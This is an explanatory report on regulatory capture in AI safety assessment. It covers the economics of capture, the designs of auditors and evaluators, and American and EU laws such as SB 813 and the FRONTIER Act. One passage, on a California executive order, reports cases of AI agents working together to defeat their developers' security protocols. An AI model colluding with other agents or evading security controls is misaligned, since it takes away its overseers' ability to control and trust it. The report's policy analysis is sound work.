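# Preventing regulatory capture in AI safety assessment: open methods, multiple evaluators and support for small developers

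## What is AI safety assessment, and what does it mean for it to be captured?

AI safety assessment is the structured examination of an AI model, or of the company that develops it, to find out whether the model could cause serious harm and whether the company keeps that risk under control. Developers still do much of this work themselves, but since 2023 several governments have set up institutes that test models, and lawmakers increasingly want someone other than the developer to do the checking. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Safety assessment is vulnerable to capture because requiring it gives power to whoever writes the tests, runs them and decides what counts as a pass, and the companies being examined know more about the technology than almost anyone who might examine them.

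### Evaluations, audits, certificates and accreditation

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could help a criminal break into computer networks. They build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model the tools an attacker would have, run it many times and count how often it gets in. They can then compare that rate with a level the developer or a regulator has defined as dangerous. The result holds for the model under those conditions, and better tools or more patient prompting might raise the rate.

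An audit checks a developer's practices and claims against a stated standard. If a company has promised that no model goes on sale before its security team signs off, an auditor asks for the sign-off records and interviews the team. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose broad audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Auditors would see non-public information and examine the whole organisation, including models used only inside the company and how managers make safety decisions. The proposal has four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best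 current practice at the lowest level and concede that the top two are not yet feasible.

Certification is a formal statement that something has met a standard. A certificate might state that a developer's procedures for protecting its model files against theft met a named security standard on a given date. Accreditation applies to the evaluator. A public body might examine a testing firm's staff, methods and finances and recognise it as competent and independent enough to run cyber evaluations, though the firm could still evaluate a particular model badly. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors with graded tiers and endorsements for specialities. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies.

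Developers' own staff have the fullest access to the models and usually test them first. Outside specialists include METR and Apollo Research, both founded as nonprofits. METR measures how long and complicated a task a model can finish on its own, and Apollo looks for signs that a model deceives the people supervising it. Commercial firms are also interested. People from UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and the AI Underwriting Company helped write the auditing proposal, as did people from METR and Apollo. Several of those arguing for audits therefore work for organisations that might supply them. Their case still deserves consideration, but this is a reason to ask who would set the terms. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments currently rely on public information and public products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract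 and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

Governments entered the field in November 2023, when the UK and the US announced AI safety institutes; Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe the three as technical bodies that centre on evaluations and have no regulatory powers. The UK institute had around £100 million until 2030, while the US institute had $10 million for 2024/25 and about a dozen staff. The two have since become the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada, France and Singapore had comparable organisations by late 2024. The European Union's AI Office has a stronger mandate, since it regulates the market as well as evaluating models. Araujo and colleagues also record the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though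 productive, might affect their impartiality.

### What capture means

The economic theory of capture goes back to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Stigler reasoned that an industry with political power would rather have control over entry than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, whereas entry controls keep them out. He noted that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Producers tend to win such contests because they are few and have much at stake. A compact group can organise, lobby, pay for campaigns and reward politicians with jobs afterwards more easily than scattered consumers can, according to a 2021 essay in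 ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

Stigler's main statistical test concerned state limits on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to them. He expected looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were better. The data supported this, with the three factors together accounting for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But good roads can carry heavier trucks, so a regulator serving the public would also have produced part of this pattern. Stigler also found that regulation does not always favor large firms. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input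 and the largest only 3.8 percent. He argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, at least where there are many of them.

Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and a reader writing in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Later work looked more closely at how influence operates. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews three-tier models in which a legislature relies on an agency to supervise a firm that knows more than either. The agency can learn things about the firm that the legislature cannot, and the firm gains if the agency keeps them quiet. An AI evaluator is in the same middle position, between a government that cannot judge a model for itself and a developer that would prefer a good report.

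Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer the most useful definition for AI. Regulation is captured when it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A claim of capture therefore needs a refutable account of the public interest, evidence that policy moved away from it, and evidence that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused a good part of the move. An industry's profit from a rule is not enough to prove capture, because coincidence, error or sound policy could also produce it. Carpenter and Moss illustrate this with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to keep the new federal railroad commission and make use of it. Scholars have long quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it records only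 the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter.

They also distinguish strong capture from weak. Suppose an honest assessment regime would prevent harm worth 100 and cost 40. If companies weaken the tests so that the regime prevents harm worth only 55, the public is still 15 better off than with no regime, and the capture is weak. If the regime prevents harm worth only 20, the public is 20 worse off, and the capture is strong. Weak capture calls for repairing the regime, while strong capture justifies abolishing or replacing it. Replacement is the likelier answer where the industry has weakened a rule that the public needs, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think corrosive capture explains most of the plausible cases of recent decades. It is the opposite of the capture that worried Stigler, in which an industry uses regulation to keep out competitors.

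They acknowledge that requiring proof of intent will leave some real capture undiagnosed, but they accept this because they think careless accusations are the more common mistake. The requirement also means that an AI assessment rule that shuts out newcomers unintentionally does not count as capture, even though the damage to competition is the same. The neutral word for that result is entrenchment, the strengthening of established companies against newcomers, whether or not anyone intended it.

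### How influence travels

Lobbying and campaign money are the most visible routes to capture. Firms can also threaten regulators, and Carpenter and Moss cite models in which a regulator who would like to serve the public holds back for fear of political or legal retaliation. Dependence on industry for information is less visible. Officials who cannot judge a technical question themselves ask people who can, and those people often work for the companies concerned. Through long contact, regulators may also come to think about problems as the industry does, perhaps without noticing the change. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's volume, calls this cultural capture.

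Movement of staff between regulators and companies contributes to all of these. It is also where people can most easily suspect capture without proof. Carpenter and Moss describe a telecommunications regulator that made a series of industry-friendly decisions. About a year later, one of its commissioners left for a senior post at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in this case but far from proven.

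The economist Bruce Yandle added a route to capture that needs no bad faith from most of those involved. His phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans brought them customers. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours private governance over regulation, applies the idea to AI. In its account, safety campaigners are the sincere Baptists, and large developers are the bootleggers because compliance costs weigh more on smaller rivals. It argues that the campaigners' moral case protects politicians who help large developers from public anger.

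R Street's account supplies a motive for capture. It describes fierce competition, with leadership passing among five or six companies, about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices down by roughly 80 percent since 2023. An established company facing that competition would welcome protection. But a motive alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test, and the same figures suggest that new companies could still enter the market when R Street wrote. R Street also claims that the results are the same whether or not the alliance is cynical. That is true of prices and market shares, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do about a rule. If campaigners won a rule on its merits and it happens to suit large firms, it may be enough to make compliance cheaper.

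### Three problems under one name

People debating AI assessment tend to use "capture" for three situations that call for different treatment. Suppose a law requires a cyber evaluation before any large model goes on sale.

In one version of the story, the biggest developer captures the legislature by persuading it to recognise only the test format that the developer's own engineers designed. Hiring more evaluators would not help, because each of them would have to apply the same biased test. Fixing this requires reopening the rule and giving officials technical advice from people the developer does not employ.

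Now suppose the law is sound, but the only approved evaluator earns most of its income from that developer and softens its report to keep the contract. The problem is then a compromised evaluator, not the text of the law. The remedy is to change who chooses and pays the evaluator, and to have somebody who can check its work and withdraw its accreditation.

In the last version, the law is fair and the evaluator is honest, but the evaluation costs $2 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of it on the evaluation, while a start-up with $5 million spends 40 percent and may give up. This happens without anyone capturing the law or the evaluator. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports that Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who extended Stigler's theory, sees this effect in rules that may do good on balance. Established drug companies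 can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. Conflict-of-interest rules would not help the start-up, which needs a cheaper test, a subsidy or lighter requirements.

Confusing these two cases leads to wasted or harmful fixes. In the first, a subsidy would pay small developers to comply with a rule written against them. In the second, exempting small developers would not correct the largest company's flattering report.

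Capture can be hard to diagnose in practice. Carpenter and Moss discuss limits on cotton dust in American textile mills, which large firms stopped trying to change once they had paid to comply. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms wanted to keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support or the general difficulty of changing American law would also explain why they stopped.

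### Why AI looks vulnerable

Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, a 2025 article in the journal *AI and Society*, is the most direct statement of the worry that rules meant to make AI safer are likely to be captured. Much of the case is that outsiders depend on developers for information. They cannot rebuild a frontier model to check a developer's claims, and Brundage and colleagues argue that meaningful assurance requires access to technical and organisational information that only the developer can grant. A financial regulator also depends on the books of the bank it supervises, but it has a long-settled legal right to see them and a large profession trained to read them. Brundage and colleagues call the standards for outside work on AI "nascent".

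Rapid change makes the problem worse. An accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer alters the model or the software around it. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues against technology-specific law and says that agencies without the expertise or resources to regulate a new technology turn to experts in the regulated industry. Rulemaking has also become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid updating their rules, so an early rule shaped by the leading companies could long outlast the conditions that prompted it. Dickinson concludes that general law on fraud, injury and contract can handle most of the problems. But such law mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and assessment is meant to find the danger earlier.

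The few leading developers fit Stigler's picture of a compact group facing a scattered public, though their rivalry weakens the comparison. Carpenter and Moss observe that firms agree more easily on lighter regulation, which can benefit all of them, than on barriers that help some and hurt others. If that holds for AI, weak tests are at least as likely as tests that shut out start-ups, and a safeguard against one may do little to prevent the other.

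Proposals to guard against both rely mainly on four measures. Evaluators could publish their methods so that outsiders can spot tests that are weak or favor a particular company. Governments could accredit several evaluators for the same work, which would end reliance on any single one but might let developers choose the most lenient. Small developers could receive exemptions, subsidies or free testing tools to offset costs that large companies can easily absorb. Regulators could revise requirements as evidence comes in so that early mistakes don't become permanent, though every revision also gives companies another chance to lobby.

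## Which laws require AI models to be assessed, and by whom?

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires a frontier developer to let an outsider assess its models for safety. Illinois will require this from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require it nationally. California has passed laws on who may work as an AI auditor, but they do not require any developer to hire one. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, and its code of practice calls for outside evaluators to take part in most cases.

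Most of these laws use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The threshold is 10^26 operations in the American laws and a tenth of that, 10^25, in the EU. The American laws also set a revenue threshold, and sometimes a spending threshold, so that the heaviest duties fall only on companies with a lot of money.

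### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, but the Act does not require them to hire any. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement and raised the revenue threshold to address opposition.

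SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deals with the evaluators instead. It creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems and models for risk. The law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. Many descriptions of the law mention a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which was in the June draft that the same committee analysed in *SB 813* (2026) but is not in the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

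The law imposes no duty on developers, so it has no compute or revenue threshold. Under one clause, nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in the state. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary.

By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its application requirements and designation criteria and decide how to suspend or end a designation. But the law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

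Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency decides whether these are good enough. SB 813 sets no common test or pass mark, so the agency could designate one applicant that proposes attacks on practice computer networks and another that proposes reviewing how a company monitors its models. The agency has to align its criteria with existing professional audit standards where practicable, partly so that results are comparable, but two IVOs could still reach different conclusions about the same model because they looked at different things.

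The agency also has to consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. For example, a flat fee of $300,000 would be lawful, but not a fee of $200,000 with another $100,000 if the model passes. The rule does not stop a dissatisfied developer from hiring a different IVO the following year. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest that impair independence, material misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

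Each IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods and describe any changes in governance or funding that bear on its independence, as well as any changes to the information in its application. It does not have to include the findings of any assessment. An IVO may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

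Developers might still volunteer because an audit could help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A company could present a good audit as evidence that it took care, but the court could still find against it. Failing to meet such a standard does not create liability by itself. The law offers no other legal benefit, so demand for IVOs will depend heavily on how much weight courts, insurers and customers give to their reports.

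AI companies will have a say in the criteria, because the agency must convene working groups of AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to work on standards and procedures.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A body that only measured what models can do would apparently not need to register.

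Registered auditors may not audit a company if they have an interest in it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that they may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted version only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are taking part in the audit. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because the state accountancy board already supervises them.

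On 18 September Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites recent cases of AI agents working, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. Mondaq reports that the order moved some of the deadlines in both laws forward by about a year. The order also called for a group of experts to recommend stronger laws within two months. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026), one of the ideas before the group was to require frontier companies to host an IVO inside their laboratories for regular audits and evaluations.

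The panel, made up of Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, reported on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes its main proposal, which would replace the voluntary approach with baseline standards set by the state and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout the training, development and deployment of their models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports further proposals to license IVOs and allow licences to be revoked for insufficient independence or expertise. The panel also asked the state to consider having officials assign evaluators to companies.

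None of this is law yet. The governor's announcement lists "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" among its new features, but the Legislature would have to enact it, and members could not introduce bills before 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised quick legislation on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, but the promise CalMatters quotes does not cover independent testing.

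### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final form closely follows SB 53. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The Act does not require an outside assessment, but developers must disclose how far, if at all, they involved third parties in assessing a model.

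Illinois's SB 315 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. California dropped this requirement and New York left it out, so Illinois's is the only one of the three state frontier laws that does not let companies decide for themselves whether an outsider examines them. The revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost, though whether such limits protect the right companies remains an open question.

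### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require outside assessment nationwide. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

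The bill sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. A large frontier developer has also had both gross revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the previous 36 months. A very large frontier developer has had both revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. The revenue and spending of a company's affiliates count towards these thresholds.

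A start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years, with revenue of $40 million, would be a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to report safety incidents and publish a report on each new model, but it would not need an auditor until its three-year revenue passed $50 million. A company with revenue of $6 billion and AI spending of $8 billion would still be in the large tier, because its spending would be below the threshold for the very large tier.

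Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire a third party to audit their compliance with it every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence but does not need a licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and, as in California, payment may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems, but may require the auditor to read the records on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy.

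Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The auditor checks only whether a company has kept the promises in its framework, while the IVO must also judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. The IVO's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether a company has kept its promises, and competent IVOs could easily disagree.

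IVOs would assess models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells, and would report at least every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which would prevent the developer from holding it back. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the company to suspend the model. The public would see redacted versions of the regular reports, and the government's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

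To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work, because the bill would give IVOs almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have assessed. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

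The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would study the market for IVOs every year. It would count the licensed organisations, judge whether they could meet demand, look for barriers to entry and evaluate how independent the organisations were of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. If cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

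The original bill would block states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. California's SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers, but the compulsory version that the governor's panel wants would clearly be banned.

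Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan is now reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not signed on to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. If both chambers do not pass H.R. 9925 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce a bill again.

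The only national commitment is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which six technology companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not legally enforceable, and a joint statement by nearly 30 countries that month also creates no legal duty to have a model assessed.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for AI systems with a particular high-risk use.

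The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The rules apply regardless of revenue, so a small company that trained a large enough model would have the same basic duties as a large company. It would have to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It would also have to reduce the risks it found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

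The Act does not require external evaluators. The Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, does. Signatories promise to have both their own staff and qualified independent external evaluators test their systemic-risk models. They may leave out the external evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks they have already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, and found none.

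The developer chooses the evaluators. The Code describes the qualifications they need, mainly expertise in the risk concerned, experience of model evaluation and good information security, but the EU has no accreditation scheme for them. A developer that has not signed the Code must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and its AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so when a company's information is insufficient.

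High-risk AI systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams, scores borrowers or helps to run power grids. Their makers must complete a conformity assessment before sale to show that the systems meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses, the maker reviews its own documentation and quality controls and signs a declaration that the system conforms, with no outside check.

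Notified bodies, which member states approve to carry out conformity assessments, have a smaller role. They must assess biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, if the maker has not fully applied the EU's harmonised technical standards. A maker that has fully applied them can choose between a notified body and self-assessment. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the product's existing approval procedure. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

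### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is covered | What the assessment covers | Who may carry it out | Mandatory? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million annual revenue | Catastrophic risks, under the company's own published framework | The developer; outsiders optional | Framework yes, outside assessment no | In force |
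| California SB 813 | Any AI developer that volunteers | Risks of an AI system or model | IVOs designated by the state | No | Signed; rules due by January 2028, with some deadlines moved forward |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors | Registration yes, audits no | Signed; registry due by January 2029, with some deadlines moved forward |
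| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million annual revenue | Catastrophic risks, under the company's own published framework | The developer; outsiders optional | Framework yes, outside assessment no | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above $500 million revenue | Annual audit | Independent auditor | Yes | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
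| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Models above 10^26 operations; over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Compliance with the developer's own framework, yearly | Competent third party, no licence needed | Would be | Bill, being reworked |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | As above, but revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Adequacy of protection against catastrophic risk, at least every six months | Licensed IVO | Would be | Bill, being reworked |
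| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Systemic risks | The developer; also external evaluators under the Code of Practice, with exceptions | Evaluation yes; external evaluators for Code signatories | In force; Commission can enforce |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of systems for listed uses and of AI in certain regulated products | Conformity with the Act's requirements | Mostly the maker; notified bodies for some biometric systems and products | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
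| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Internal controls | Outside auditors | No | Signed September 2026 |

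## How could an assessment requirement protect the largest companies?

A law that requires the same assessment of every developer can cost small developers far more than large ones. Revenue thresholds spare most small American companies for now, but the EU's rules for the largest models have no revenue threshold. How much a requirement favours large companies depends on the fee, the wait for an evaluator, and who wrote the tests and standards.

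### A fee that is the same for companies of any size

A fixed cost does not depend on how much a company sells, so the fixed cost per unit falls as sales grow. If an assessment has a fixed cost of $2 million and supplying each subscriber costs another $5, a developer with 100,000 subscribers has an average cost of $25 per subscriber, of which $20 pays for the assessment. A developer with 100 million subscribers has an average cost of $5.02.

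Assessment costs do not fall in proportion to a company's customer numbers, because a model or an organisation is not much quicker to examine when it has fewer customers. The evaluator's fee is only part of the cost. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of whether developers keep their own safety promises, senior managers also have to negotiate the terms, lawyers may have to oversee the release of documents, and staff may have to sit for interviews. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so reviews may be too expensive for smaller AI companies.

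An assessment fee F deters only newcomers that would otherwise expect to make a profit smaller than F. Suppose a company expects to sell q units at price p, with running costs of v per unit and other fixed costs K, mainly for training its model. It will enter the market if (p − v)q is greater than K + F, so the fee changes its decision only when (p − v)q falls between K and K + F. For example, if K is $30 million and F is $2 million, a company that expects to earn $31 million over its running costs would make $1 million without the assessment and lose $1 million with it, so it stays out. A company expecting $40 million enters anyway, and one expecting $25 million would not have entered even without the fee.

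An established company is harder to drive out because it has already spent K and cannot get it back. It will keep selling as long as (p − v)q covers F alone. In the example, a $2 million fee keeps out a newcomer expecting $31 million, but an established company with the same sales would keep paying even a $20 million fee.

### Gaining from a rule that costs money

A large company might favour a costly rule even though it has to pay too. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a competitor's costs requires no such loss, because the competitor cuts its output straight away and the large company can then raise its price or win customers. It gains even if the competitor survives. They also observed that a mandatory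 product standard may shut out rivals while being "virtually costless" to the company that benefits.

One economic model has a dominant company and a fringe of small ones. The small companies sell as much as is profitable at the market price, and the dominant company supplies the rest of the market. When a rule raises the small companies' costs, they sell less at any given price, which leaves more of the market to the dominant company. The dominant company gains if the rule raises the price it can charge for its existing output by more than it raises its average cost.

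Suppose a large company sells 10 million subscriptions at $20, and a new rule adds 50 cents to its cost per subscription and $3 to its rivals'. If the price rises to $21, the company earns another 50 cents on each subscription, or $5 million. But if customers would cancel rather than pay more than $20, it cannot raise the price and loses $5 million. Raising rivals' costs therefore works best where customers have few alternatives, and free models that anyone can download would weaken the strategy.

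Unlike a cost that rises with sales, a flat assessment fee does not change the cost of supplying one more customer, so existing rivals that stay in the market have no reason to sell less. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz apply the same model to government rules in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (1984) and observe that a potential entrant considers its average cost, which includes the fee. A flat fee can therefore raise prices by keeping newcomers out or pushing some rivals to leave. Most of the earlier theory concerned variable costs, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*.

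None of this proves that companies support such rules to raise their rivals' costs. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz found little conclusive evidence of that motive, at least as the only explanation for a law, and noted that a rule can benefit both consumers and a group of producers. They suggested using the model to rule out explanations. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to be profitable for the companies that supported it, profit cannot explain their support. If it could, investigators still need the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require before calling the rule capture.

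### Waiting for an evaluator

When a law requires an assessment before release, a developer needs an evaluator with time to do it, and there are not many. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding every expert who holds shares in a frontier developer could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar only lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else to disclose theirs. They also doubt that auditors could keep each client below 10 or 15 percent of their income, a common limit in other kinds of auditing, because there are so few frontier developers.

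Other professions could not fill the gap quickly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* compares six kinds of firm that might conduct these reviews. Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research understand frontier models but have limited capacity. The four largest accounting firms have the staff and the reputation but know little about frontier AI, and may find the market too small to be worth entering.

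Waiting for an assessment does more damage to a company with one product than to a large developer, which can keep selling its current model and book an evaluator's time a year ahead. A start-up may have nothing to sell until the report arrives. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, objects that the FRONTIER Act's yearly study of the evaluator market would describe a shortage only after it had formed. It wants Congress to make evaluators publish their waiting times and to consider letting developers take valid results from one evaluator to another.

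The EU has had a shortage of this kind with medical devices. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, required notified bodies to qualify again under stricter rules and manufacturers to obtain new certificates for devices already on sale. Too few bodies qualified in time to handle the work. In March 2023 the EU cited their insufficient capacity when it passed Regulation 2023/607, which moved the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

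The extension applied only to devices that already complied with the old rules, either through a certificate or, for some types, through the manufacturer's own declaration. A company with a new device still had to queue for a new certificate, so the extension favoured products already on the market. This is not quite the same as favouring large companies, since many small manufacturers had older devices too. But it suggests that when assessment capacity runs short, governments may find it easier to protect existing products than to speed up the assessment of new ones.

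AI could face the same problem. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* described qualified notified bodies as "in extremely short supply". It also warned that the cost of staff training, legal fees and equipment could keep small notified bodies out of the market, which would make assessments more expensive in the early years. The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone carried out the study before the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021. Under the final Act, a shortage would affect only the minority of high-risk systems that need a notified body.

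### A worked example

If a hypothetical law required a $2 million assessment before a model went on sale, the fee would be 20 percent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 million and 0.02 percent for one with revenue of $10 billion.

The only suitable evaluator is fully booked for the next nine months. The small developer spends $1 million a month on salaries and computing while it waits, so the delay costs $9 million, four and a half times the fee. Together, the fee and the delay cost more than the developer's annual revenue.

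If the small developer leaves the market and all its customers move to the large one, the large developer gains $10 million in sales. If it keeps half of that as profit, it earns $5 million. After paying $2 million for its own assessment, it is $3 million better off because of the rule. It would break even with $4 million in new sales.

The gain is less certain when there are several large developers. If five of them each pay $2 million, the rule costs them $10 million in total, but the departing company's customers bring them only $5 million in profit. They would need two such companies to leave to break even. They could still favour the rule if one of the small companies might have become a serious rival, because avoiding that could be worth much more than $5 million a year.

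### Tests that a newcomer cannot contest

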